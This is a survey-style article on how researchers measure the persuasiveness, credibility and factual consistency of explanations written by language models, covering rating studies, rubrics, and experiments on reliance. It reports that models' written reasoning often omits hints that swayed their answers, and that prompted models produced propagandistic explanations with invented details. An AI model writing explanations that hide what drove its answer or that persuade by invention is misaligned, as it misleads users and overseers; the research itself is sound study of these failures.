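# Automatic evaluation of persuasiveness and factual consistency in generated explanations

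## Explanations, persuasiveness and factual consistency defined

A *generated explanation* is text that a language model writes to support or account for an answer, a verdict, a prediction or a recommendation. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which usually include an explanation when a user asks, for example, whether a health claim is true or which of two job offers looks better.

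Researchers ask whether a generated explanation convinces people and whether its facts are correct. A fluent explanation may persuade readers even if it contains an invented figure, and an accurate one may fail to persuade them. Research on persuasion and research on factual accuracy also developed largely separately, and their terminology conflicts in a few places.

### Kinds of explanation

Many methods for explaining a language model only identify parts of its input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the results highlight explanations, which mark the words that most influenced the model's prediction. Highlights cannot introduce false facts because they only repeat words from the input, whereas free-text explanations can because the model may add material from outside it.

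Explanations in free text come in several kinds:

- A rationale for a choice. Elaraby and colleagues, in work that Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, describe, had models pick the better of two arguments and write a persuasive case for the pick.
- Step-by-step reasoning shown with an answer, also known as chain of thought. Researchers introduced it to make models more accurate, and it doubles as an explanation once a user can read it.
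- A justification written afterwards, when the answer already stands.
- A narrative account of a prediction, which turns the output of some other system (a risk score, say, and the factors that drove it) into a paragraph.
- A fact-check explanation, which sets out how the evidence bears on a claim.

Whether an explanation can influence a model's answer depends on which the model generates first. In a predict-then-explain design, as Sun describes it, the model draws the answer *ŷ* from *p*(*ŷ* | *x*), where *x* is the input, and then draws the explanation *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*). The explanation cannot have produced the answer, because the answer came first. In an explain-then-predict design, the model draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then *ŷ* from *p*(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*), so the explanation may influence the answer.

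An explanation can be good even when the answer it supports is wrong. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores free-text rationales by how much new information they add in support of an answer. The baseline is a vacuous rationale, which just joins the question and answer into a sentence. For example, if a model answers "refrigerator" when asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. The score compares the probability that one model assigns to the answer given only this restatement with the probability that another assigns when also given the real rationale. A rationale for an incorrect answer gets a positive score if it supports that answer and adds new information, so Chen and colleagues treat the score as a supplement to accuracy.

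One invented fact-check will serve as the running example. The claim is "the drug halves heart attacks". The source is the report of a trial with 4,000 patients in two equal groups, with 50 heart attacks in the control group and 40 in the treated group. A model calls the claim false and explains its verdict in three sentences:

> The trial enrolled 4,000 patients. Heart attacks fell by 20%. The maker later withdrew the drug.

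The enrolment figure appears in the source. The 20% reduction follows by arithmetic, since (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2. Halving would have meant 25 heart attacks among the treated patients rather than 40. The source contains nothing about a withdrawal.

### Persuasion, rational and otherwise

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, add that the effort must appeal to the other party's own decision-making. This condition excludes coercion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, similarly describe persuasion as something a person can, in principle, resist.

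Both papers divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence that the other person can examine, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. Some philosophers reserve "persuasion" for the rational kind, but Jones and Bergen prefer the broader sense, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both kinds.

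They also doubt that a sharp line exists, and they name the selective use of facts as a hard case. In the drug trial, for example, heart attacks were less frequent in the treated group, at 2.0% of patients rather than 2.5%. A writer can truthfully call this a 20% reduction or a reduction of half a percentage point, and can choose the figure that will impress the reader more.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation by its process, so an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is manipulative even when it fails. Whether the attempt changes anyone's mind is a separate question of outcome. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in influencing people, so counting these cues in a text is no substitute for measuring the text's effect on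 readers.

The word "intentional" is hard to apply to language models because philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen suggest looking instead at mechanisms. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data held examples, because developers rewarded persuasive output in later training, or because the prompt asked for it. The definition fits awkwardly when a user only asks a model to explain an answer. Nobody has asked the model to persuade the reader, but the explanation may still do so. A measure of *actual persuasion* can ignore intention and record the change in belief, choice or behaviour that the explanation causes.

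### Perceived persuasiveness, credibility and plausibility

*Perceived persuasiveness* is how convincing people say an explanation is, whether they rate it on a scale or pick the better of two. Noels and colleagues class such judgements as proxies, because a reader can find a message well argued without changing their view. Measuring actual persuasion requires a before-and-after comparison or a control group, preferably both. In the drug example, asking readers to score the explanation from 1 to 7 would measure perceived persuasiveness. Asking them how likely the claim is, before and after reading the explanation, would come closer to measuring actual persuasion. A control group should still see the verdict "false" with no explanation, because the verdict alone may cause most of the change.

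*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 results, after correcting for measurement error. The two therefore share about 17% of their variation. The meta-analysis covered messages for communication campaigns, so it offers only indirect evidence about explanations from language models. A positive correlation also doesn't establish that the higher-rated of two messages would change more minds.

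*Credibility* is how trustworthy and competent readers take the explanation or its source to be. It can make persuasion easier, but it is not the same as persuasion. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which readers who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent, yet were just as willing to follow the advice. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes *trust*, a related but more practical idea, as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. *Reliance* is a measurable quantity, the share of cases in which a person follows the AI's answer, right or wrong, so high reliance is desirable only if the answers are good.

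Explainable AI research has its own term, plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses for how convincing an explanation is to humans. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this property is also called "persuasiveness". Studies that measure plausibility by asking people how convincing a text is are measuring perceived persuasiveness. But Sun points out that work on highlights often scores plausibility by overlap with the words that human annotators marked, without asking anyone whether the explanation is convincing. Sun also distinguishes plausibility from utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal such as making a more accurate decision.

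### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* contrasts plausibility with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Its example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. The generator learns what a convincing explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties its text to how the model decided.

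The problem is subtler when a model explains its own answers. Turpin and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. Models often shifted towards the hinted answer, and their written reasoning typically didn't mention the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are open to doubt in general, because a model writes them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about how it reached its prediction. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. These results are compatible, because an explanation can contain real information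 about a model's behaviour and still omit what changed a particular answer.

Other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean something different. In work on summaries and other generated text, an output is faithful if the input supports it, regardless of how the model produced it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that many researchers confuse the two meanings. From here on, *reasoning faithfulness* means that the explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and *factual consistency* means that a given source supports every claim in the text.

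The drug example shows how factual consistency differs from faithfulness. Suppose the model rejected the claim because "halves heart attacks" resembles the advertising slogans in its training data, and then wrote about the trial. The sentence on the 20% fall would be consistent with the source but unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Conversely, if a model recalls the wrong figure from the trial, relies on it and reports it in the explanation, the explanation is faithful but factually wrong.

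### Factual consistency and factual correctness

Consistency with a source differs from truth. An explanation has *factual correctness* if it contradicts no reference and makes no false specific claim about the world. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the difference formally for answers to short questions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, where they call the consistency criterion "reference faithfulness".

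Let *a* be the answer, *R* the reference, and claims(*a*) the set of individual claims in the answer. Write *R* ⊨ *c* when the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts *c*. Each criterion is an indicator that takes the value 1 for a faulty answer and 0 for a sound one:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c\right]$$

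$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; \left(\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c)\right)\right]$$

The consistency indicator is triggered by a single unsupported claim. The correctness indicator is triggered only by a claim that the reference contradicts or by a false specific claim, such as a wrong date, name or number. The distinction between *R* ⊭ *c* and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* matters because a reference that does not address a claim neither supports nor contradicts it. Here, true(*c*) records the annotators' judgment, based on the reference and, where that did not suffice, outside sources such as Wikipedia.

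Valjakka and colleagues work through four cases. The table adapts their question about the capital of France, whose reference answer is just "Paris".

| Case | Answer | Consistency indicator | Correctness indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, false detail added | Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, true detail added | Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

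The criteria agree on three of these but disagree on the true addition. The detail about the river is true of Paris, but the one-word reference does not contain it, so a strict consistency check counts the answer as faulty.

In the drug example, the trial report neither supports nor contradicts the sentence about the withdrawal, so the explanation fails on factual consistency whether or not the maker withdrew the drug. Its factual correctness, however, depends on whether the withdrawal happened. The withdrawal has no bearing on whether the drug halves heart attacks, but the sentence about it could easily sway a reader more than any other.

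Support also depends on wording. "Heart attacks fell by 20%" restates the counts, while "The drug prevents one heart attack in five" attributes the drop to the drug. A gap of ten cases among 4,000 patients could well arise by chance, so a careful judge should hesitate to call the second version supported.

An answer with no claims, such as "I am not sure", gets a 0 on both formulas, so neither criterion penalises an explanation for being empty. The four cases also rest on the assumption that the reference is correct. If a source contains an error and the explanation repeats it, the explanation is both consistent and incorrect. The annotators in this study would seldom record such a case, since they treated the reference as their primary evidence, but a fact-checker working from an inaccurate report will encounter it.

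The right criterion depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues accept that consistency is often the right target when a model must summarise a document or answer from retrieved evidence, because an unsupported addition is then a fault even if it is true. They object to benchmarks that are meant to test correctness but label answers by consistency. This substitution is easy to miss because the popular word "hallucination" is used for both kinds of failure.

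### Automatic measures and how to compare them with people

Researchers can test whether an explanation is persuasive, or whether its claims are accurate, by having people read it, but this is slow and expensive. Sun notes that researchers often run human evaluation on only a small subset of the explanations they generate. Dementaviciute and colleagues add that human studies are often infeasible for high-risk kinds of persuasion. For example, an experimenter can't let a model persuade real people to hand over their savings.

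Researchers therefore use models as stand-ins for people. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or label another model's text. A *simulated persuadee* is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. An *entailment model* is trained only to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. All three need to be checked against human judgement, usually with a few common statistics.

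Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, human or machine, after a correction for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa is 0.808. If 90% of explanations are sound, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect human rater 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

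Rank correlation suits scores on different scales because it depends only on order. Spearman's *ρ* is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, and Kendall's *τ* compares the number of item pairs that two measures put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Two measures can rank models identically even when neither correctly predicts how people respond to the explanations.

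Error rates show which way a judge errs. For a factual judge, a *false positive* (FP) is a sound text that the judge flags as faulty, and a *false negative* (FN) is a faulty text that it passes. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of sound texts flagged, and the false-negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of faulty texts passed. Here TN is the number of sound texts passed, and TP is the number of faulty texts flagged.

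Suppose the maker did withdraw the drug, and the goal is factual correctness. Human annotators would pass the explanation, but a judge that requires support from the trial report would flag it. This false positive comes from the choice of criterion rather than from careless reading, a pattern that Valjakka and colleagues found repeatedly across 900 answers. A judge can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other by flagging more or less readily. Signal detection measures are designed to separate that readiness from the ability to tell faulty texts from sound ones.

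## Studies in which people rate explanations

Rating studies are the simplest way to measure perceived persuasiveness, and they differ mainly in how raters answer. On a Likert scale, the rater marks agreement with a statement such as "this explanation is convincing", usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). With a rubric, the rater decides whether the explanation meets each written criterion. In a ranking, the rater puts two or more explanations in order. Elaraby and colleagues used rankings for rationales.

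One rater's 4 on a Likert scale may be another's 3, so differences between average scores can reflect who did the rating. Ranking avoids this problem but doesn't measure absolute quality, so the better of two explanations may still be poor. A rubric shows where an explanation falls short, though only on the criteria its designers included.

In the drug example, a rater could give the explanation 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness, or rank it above a shorter version that omits the withdrawal, without opening the trial report. A rubric would lead the rater to the invented sentence only if it required every statement to appear in the report.

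### The aims of explanations in recommender systems

Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, worked out early on that "good" can mean several things. Tintarev and Masthoff listed seven aims for an explanation, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) summarises:

- Transparency: showing how the system works.
- Scrutability: letting users tell the system that it is wrong.
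- Trust: increasing users' confidence in the system.
- Effectiveness: helping users pursue their own aims.
- Efficiency: helping users decide faster.
- Persuasiveness: changing users' beliefs or behaviour.
- Satisfaction: increasing the benefit that users feel they get.

These aims can conflict. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) treats persuasiveness as an increase in the chance that users will interact with an item. Such an increase mainly benefits sellers and other providers, and an explanation can produce it without honestly reflecting how the system chose the item. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) adds that persuasiveness can reduce effectiveness, since an explanation that nudges people towards an item may not help them judge whether it suits them.

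Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction by questionnaire. For persuasiveness, as *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) notes, they can measure either the perceived or the actual kind. *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems* (2018), a study of film recommendations, takes the second route. Let *U* be the set of users and *N* the number of films recommended to each. Write *r* for a user's rating of a film without the explanation, *r*ᵉ for the rating with it, and *r*ᵗ for the rating after watching the trailer:

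$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(r^{e}_{ui} - r_{ui}\right)$$

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|r^{e}_{ui} - r^{t}_{ui}\right|$$

Despite its name, effectiveness is measured as an error, so lower is better. Suppose a user rates a film 3 without the explanation, 5 with it and 2 after the trailer. The explanation scores +2 on persuasiveness (5 − 3), but it misled the user about the film, with an effectiveness error of 3 (5 − 2).

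*Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) takes the rating users give an item after reading only the explanation and subtracts the rating they give after reading the item's full description. A positive result counts as persuasiveness and a result near zero as effectiveness. In its user study, the average difference was 0.2 for explanations meant to motivate a choice and −0.3 for explanations based on the item's content. Because the differences are averaged with their signs, errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the users overrate an item by two points and half underrate it by two, the average is zero even though the explanation misled every user.

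In both studies, people rate the film or other item rather than the explanation, so the measure is closer to actual persuasion. In most studies of text from language models, people answer questions about the explanation itself.

### Rubrik's CUBE

Untrained raters asked whether an explanation is "good" have to supply their own criteria. To address this, *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) introduces a rubric modelled on those teachers use to mark essays. The rubric, called Rubrik, sorts explanations into three nested types by the components they contain. Each type adds its own quality requirements, called dimensions.

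| Type | Components it must contain | Dimensions it must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action (such as choosing an answer) and a reason | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | All of the above, plus evidence | All of the above, plus plausibility |
| Argument | All of the above, plus emotional appeals and qualifiers | All of the above, plus stance clarity |

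The evaluator works down the table through a series of yes-or-no decisions. An explanation that lacks an action or a reason gets the label "none". If it has both, the evaluator checks the six dimensions of a commentary. Failing any of them makes the explanation a bad commentary and ends the evaluation. An explanation must pass all six to be considered as a justification, and must be a good justification to be considered as an argument. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues associate arguments with an intent to persuade.

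The drug explanation gives a verdict, a reason and figures from a trial, so it could reach the level of a justification. An evaluator might rate it lower on conciseness because the sentence about the withdrawal is irrelevant. But none of the eight dimensions measures consistency with a source. The closest is plausibility, and the sentence could rate highly on that because a maker might well withdraw a drug.

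The accompanying dataset, CUBE, contains 26,420 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions come from four tasks: picking the most likely continuation of a text, naming a logical fallacy, answering reading comprehension questions, and grading English learners' essays. Six language models from 2024 explained their answers to all 4,000 questions, and seven people wrote another 2,420 explanations for a subset of them. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also kept explanations of wrong answers.

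Two human experts applied the rubric to 920 of these explanations. Their agreement averaged 0.86 on the type and 0.878 on the components and dimensions. The team used its own measure of agreement instead of kappa because standard measures handle nested labels poorly. Its measure penalises a disagreement according to how far apart the two labels are in the hierarchy. Most explanations were justifications and few were bad, so two evaluators could often agree just by favouring the common labels. The team noticed this problem when it compared the models as evaluators, because the models tended to choose "justification". GPT-4o, which came closest to the humans, scored 0.841 and 0.86 on the first measure but only 0.476 on a second one designed to correct for this tendency. It then served as a third evaluator and rated a further 4,140 explanations without human help.

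The main fault in the models' explanations was wordiness. Lack of conciseness was the problem in about 97% of the open models' bad commentaries and 99% of the closed models', while grammar and word choice were rarely problems. People were more concise, but their explanations more often failed on coherence. The scoring order probably contributes to this result, because conciseness is scored before plausibility, so a wordy explanation with implausible evidence counts only as a bad commentary. Newer models may be less wordy.

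The quality labels are a poor guide to whether the answers were right. In essay grading, the models chose the correct level 47.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people, yet the evaluators judged few explanations bad on any task. On three of the tasks, wrong answers tended to come with commentaries and right answers with justifications. On the fallacy task, however, the models tended to write arguments, the most persuasive type, when they were wrong. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric does not directly assess the quality of the reasoning.

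### Narratives about a model's predictions

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns et al., 2023) tested whether a narrative can make technical explanations easier to use. One method of producing such explanations, SHAP, assigns each input feature a contribution to a prediction. For a loan application, it might produce a chart of about twenty features with positive and negative weights. The researchers gave GPT-4 the SHAP values and asked for a fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the predictive model might have made its prediction.

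In one survey, 66 lay readers each saw two such stories, about predictions that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They answered yes or no to whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction, and 93.2% of the answers were yes. The readers saw only the features and the story, without any SHAP output to compare it with, but later work sometimes describes the result as a comparison. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, reports that users found the narratives more convincing than the explanations alone in 93% of cases. Martens and colleagues themselves write "more convincing" at one point.

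Thirty-six data scientists answered the same question while looking at the SHAP values and chart, and 77.8% of their answers were yes. The drop could be due to their training or to being able to check the story against the numbers. Five of them objected that the stories relied on assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". The paper's sample story about a loan applicant contains a clearer error, since it describes the applicant as living in "their own house" although the data list the housing as rented.

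A second survey concerned photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. The technical explanation was a counterfactual, a part of the image that changes the label when blurred. For example, the classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. Eighty-two people wrote their own explanation of each mistake and then compared it with one from GPT-4. They found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases.

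GPT-4 also wrote explanations without being given the counterfactual, and these reached 66.8%. For the lighthouse, this explanation gave the building's elongated shape as the reason and did not mention the cloud. Readers could not tell that it was a guess about the classifier. Both percentages count ties in GPT-4's favour, so the team's 50% benchmark is lenient. If answers had split evenly between "mine", "equal" and "GPT-4's", the figure would have been 67%.

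Another survey tested understanding directly by asking 68 people four questions about a credit model. They answered each question once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | With story | With chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Predict how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
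| Select the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Decide on the loan | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. So the stories improved comprehension, in one case by 50 points, but did not make people more likely to decide as the model did. A person who understands a model may have good reason to disagree with it, so the third result does not mean the stories failed. Each question concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may arise because some cases were easier than others.

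People's impressions of an explanation can differ from their performance with it. In the same survey, 72.1% of respondents preferred the stories for speed, but respondents took 10.6% longer to answer with them. This difference was not significant.

### Experiments that vary style and error

Raters may favour fluent text because it is often also better informed. Experiments on credibility can separate the two by changing the style while holding the content fixed.

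In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied 477 people who believed they were helping to test a health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. People who received the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

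The experiment also varied whether and how people could verify an answer. Some had no means of checking, some saw a warning icon, some had to click a verification button to proceed, and others could click one if they wished. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been warier from the start, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) indeed found, in *The Decision to Verify*, that whether people check a chatbot's answers depends on their characteristics, and that some always check while others never do.

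Because the assistant was never right, the experiment can't show that a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The style might raise the credibility of correct answers by just as much, which would mean it increases trust in general. That would still be harmful whenever the answer is wrong.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes an experiment that varied accuracy as well as eloquence. Users rated an eloquent system with incorrect information just as highly as a curt system with correct answers. If eloquence and accuracy each add a fixed number of points to a rating, this result means that they add the same number, but it doesn't show how large that number is. Users may have penalised the errors heavily and rewarded the eloquence just as heavily, or they may have cared little about either, so the equal ratings don't establish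 that they missed the errors. Measuring the size of each effect requires comparing systems that differ in only one respect, such as an eloquent system that is right and an eloquent one that is wrong.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the style. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm tone increased agreement with incorrect answers. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors in an experiment using a difficult quiz (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*). In a study of 24 people at Aalborg University, participants generally rated confident answers as more credible, but some lost trust when the chatbot seemed too sure of itself.

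Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Their credibility ratings depended mainly on their own characteristics, including how far they already accepted the scientific consensus. A positive tone and richer content were also correlated with higher ratings, but Wang did not assign the style of the answers, so the study can't show that either caused them.

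### Fluency, missed errors and the case for ratings

Ratings are popular because they are quick to collect. In the image survey by Martens and colleagues, people took 68 seconds on average to write an explanation of a mistake and 5 seconds to read and judge one by GPT-4. The team presents this as a saving of time, but about five seconds is only long enough to form an impression and hardly long enough to check a fact.

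Most raters could not check the facts even with more time, because they have no source to compare with the text. A false statement then affects the rating only if it sounds wrong or the rater knows it is false. An invented detail can even raise the rating by making the text more specific. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people rated a model arguing for a conspiracy theory as more informative than one arguing against it. Recruiting experts only partly helps, because expert and lay raters can disagree about what is correct.

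One argument for ratings is that the reader's impression is sometimes what matters. An accurate explanation still fails as communication if readers find it confusing. Martens and colleagues point out that European data protection law requires information for the public to be concise, easy to understand and in plain language. A text's intended readers can best judge whether it meets that standard. Specialists may want something else. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to do so for a general audience.

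This reply is convincing for texts whose facts somebody has already checked. A health agency could ask readers whether the drug's effect is clearer as a 20% reduction or as half a percentage point. Asking which version is more persuasive would be riskier, because readers would probably favour the larger-sounding number. Even a clarity rating only measures how clear the text seemed, so comprehension questions like those in the credit survey better test whether readers understood it.

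When texts have not been checked, a study can give raters the source and ask about accuracy separately from style. One of the data scientists remarked that checking a story against the numbers and charts is easier than writing it from scratch. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues that grades narratives separately on accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives did particularly well on accuracy and completeness and sometimes less well on conciseness, a pattern that a single overall score would have hidden.

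## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

In a decision experiment, people see a case and an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and then make their own choice. Comparing the choices made with and without the explanation measures how much it actually persuades people, whereas a rating records what they think of it. Researchers also pick cases with known answers so they can check whether people chose correctly.

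### Reliance, accuracy and discrimination

The simplest behavioural measure is reliance, or how often people follow the AI, but it is a poor indicator of decision quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases. People who follow it two-thirds of the time could be right in every case, if they override exactly its errors, or in only a third of cases, if they follow all its errors.

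Researchers therefore split reliance by whether the AI was right. Following a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the rate at which people follow its right answers, and *b* the rate at which they follow its wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision:

$$\text{reliance} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

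Suppose people judge 100 health claims like the one about the drug, and the AI's verdict is right on 75 of them. These invented figures show how reliance can rise while accuracy stays flat:

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed, out of 75 | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong verdicts followed, out of 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Reliance | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong verdicts overridden, out of 25 | 15 | 10 |
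| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The explanations persuaded people to follow ten more verdicts, five right and five wrong, so overall accuracy did not change. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at judging the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following an AI more often, even blindly, can raise expected accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, this happens whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Signal detection theory separates the general tendency to follow advice from *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. *d′* is 0 if people follow right and wrong advice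 equally often. In the table, *d′* falls from 1.09 to 0.86 with the explanations, so people discriminate less well even though their accuracy is the same.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used a signal detection approach to analyze ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI disagreed with a person's own answer, people adopted its advice in 34% of cases if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong, but not well.

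This analysis requires knowing what people thought beforehand. In a two-stage experiment, people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The design separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the AI, but answering first may make people more careful than they would be in everyday use.

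Experiments also commonly measure response time and *confidence calibration*, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, since a slow answer may mean careful checking or confusion.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations compared

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues tested whether making explanations more persuasive changes people's decisions. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted from a short profile whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Within each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction, and three other groups of 40 also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person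 completed 20 test trials, rating their confidence after each choice and then learning whether they were right.

The prompts for the three kinds of explanation differed only in their final instruction. The neutral prompt asked for an explanation, the mild one added "using a persuasive style", and the extreme one asked for a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. One extreme explanation described a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". It also called her 28-hour working week a strategic choice, though nothing in her profile supports that.

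The team preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that it recorded them in advance so that it could not pick whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls as persuasiveness increases | No significant difference between conditions (*p* = 0.44) |
| Reliance | Rises as persuasiveness increases | Differed between conditions (*p* = 0.03), but did not rise steadily |
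| Confidence calibration | Best without persuasive language | No substantial effect of explanations |

Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. Adding persuasive language to an explanation therefore did not increase reliance further. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may have found the extreme versions unconvincing.

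The team then looked into why higher reliance had not brought higher accuracy. Much of the increase in reliance seemed to come on trials where the AI was wrong. This fits the formula above. With an AI that is right about 70% of the time, accuracy stays flat only if reliance on wrong answers rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. But each person saw only about six wrong predictions, so the reliance rates on those trials are noisy, and the team had not planned this comparison.

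Two other exploratory results are weak evidence against persuasive explanations. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with mild persuasion and 23.8% with extreme persuasion, but these differences were not significant. People also took much longer to decide under extreme persuasion. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on screen, so waiting for the text did not cause the delay. They may have been rereading it or puzzling over its style.

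The extreme condition does not isolate persuasiveness, because its prompt also produced exaggeration and manipulative language. A strong argument in sober prose might have increased reliance even though these explanations did not. The explanations were also one-shot, so participants could not ask questions or get replies to their objections. They came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. When the team gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, automatic measures of tone and persuasive language showed a broadly similar pattern across conditions, but no participants read the newer texts.

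### When explanations help people catch errors

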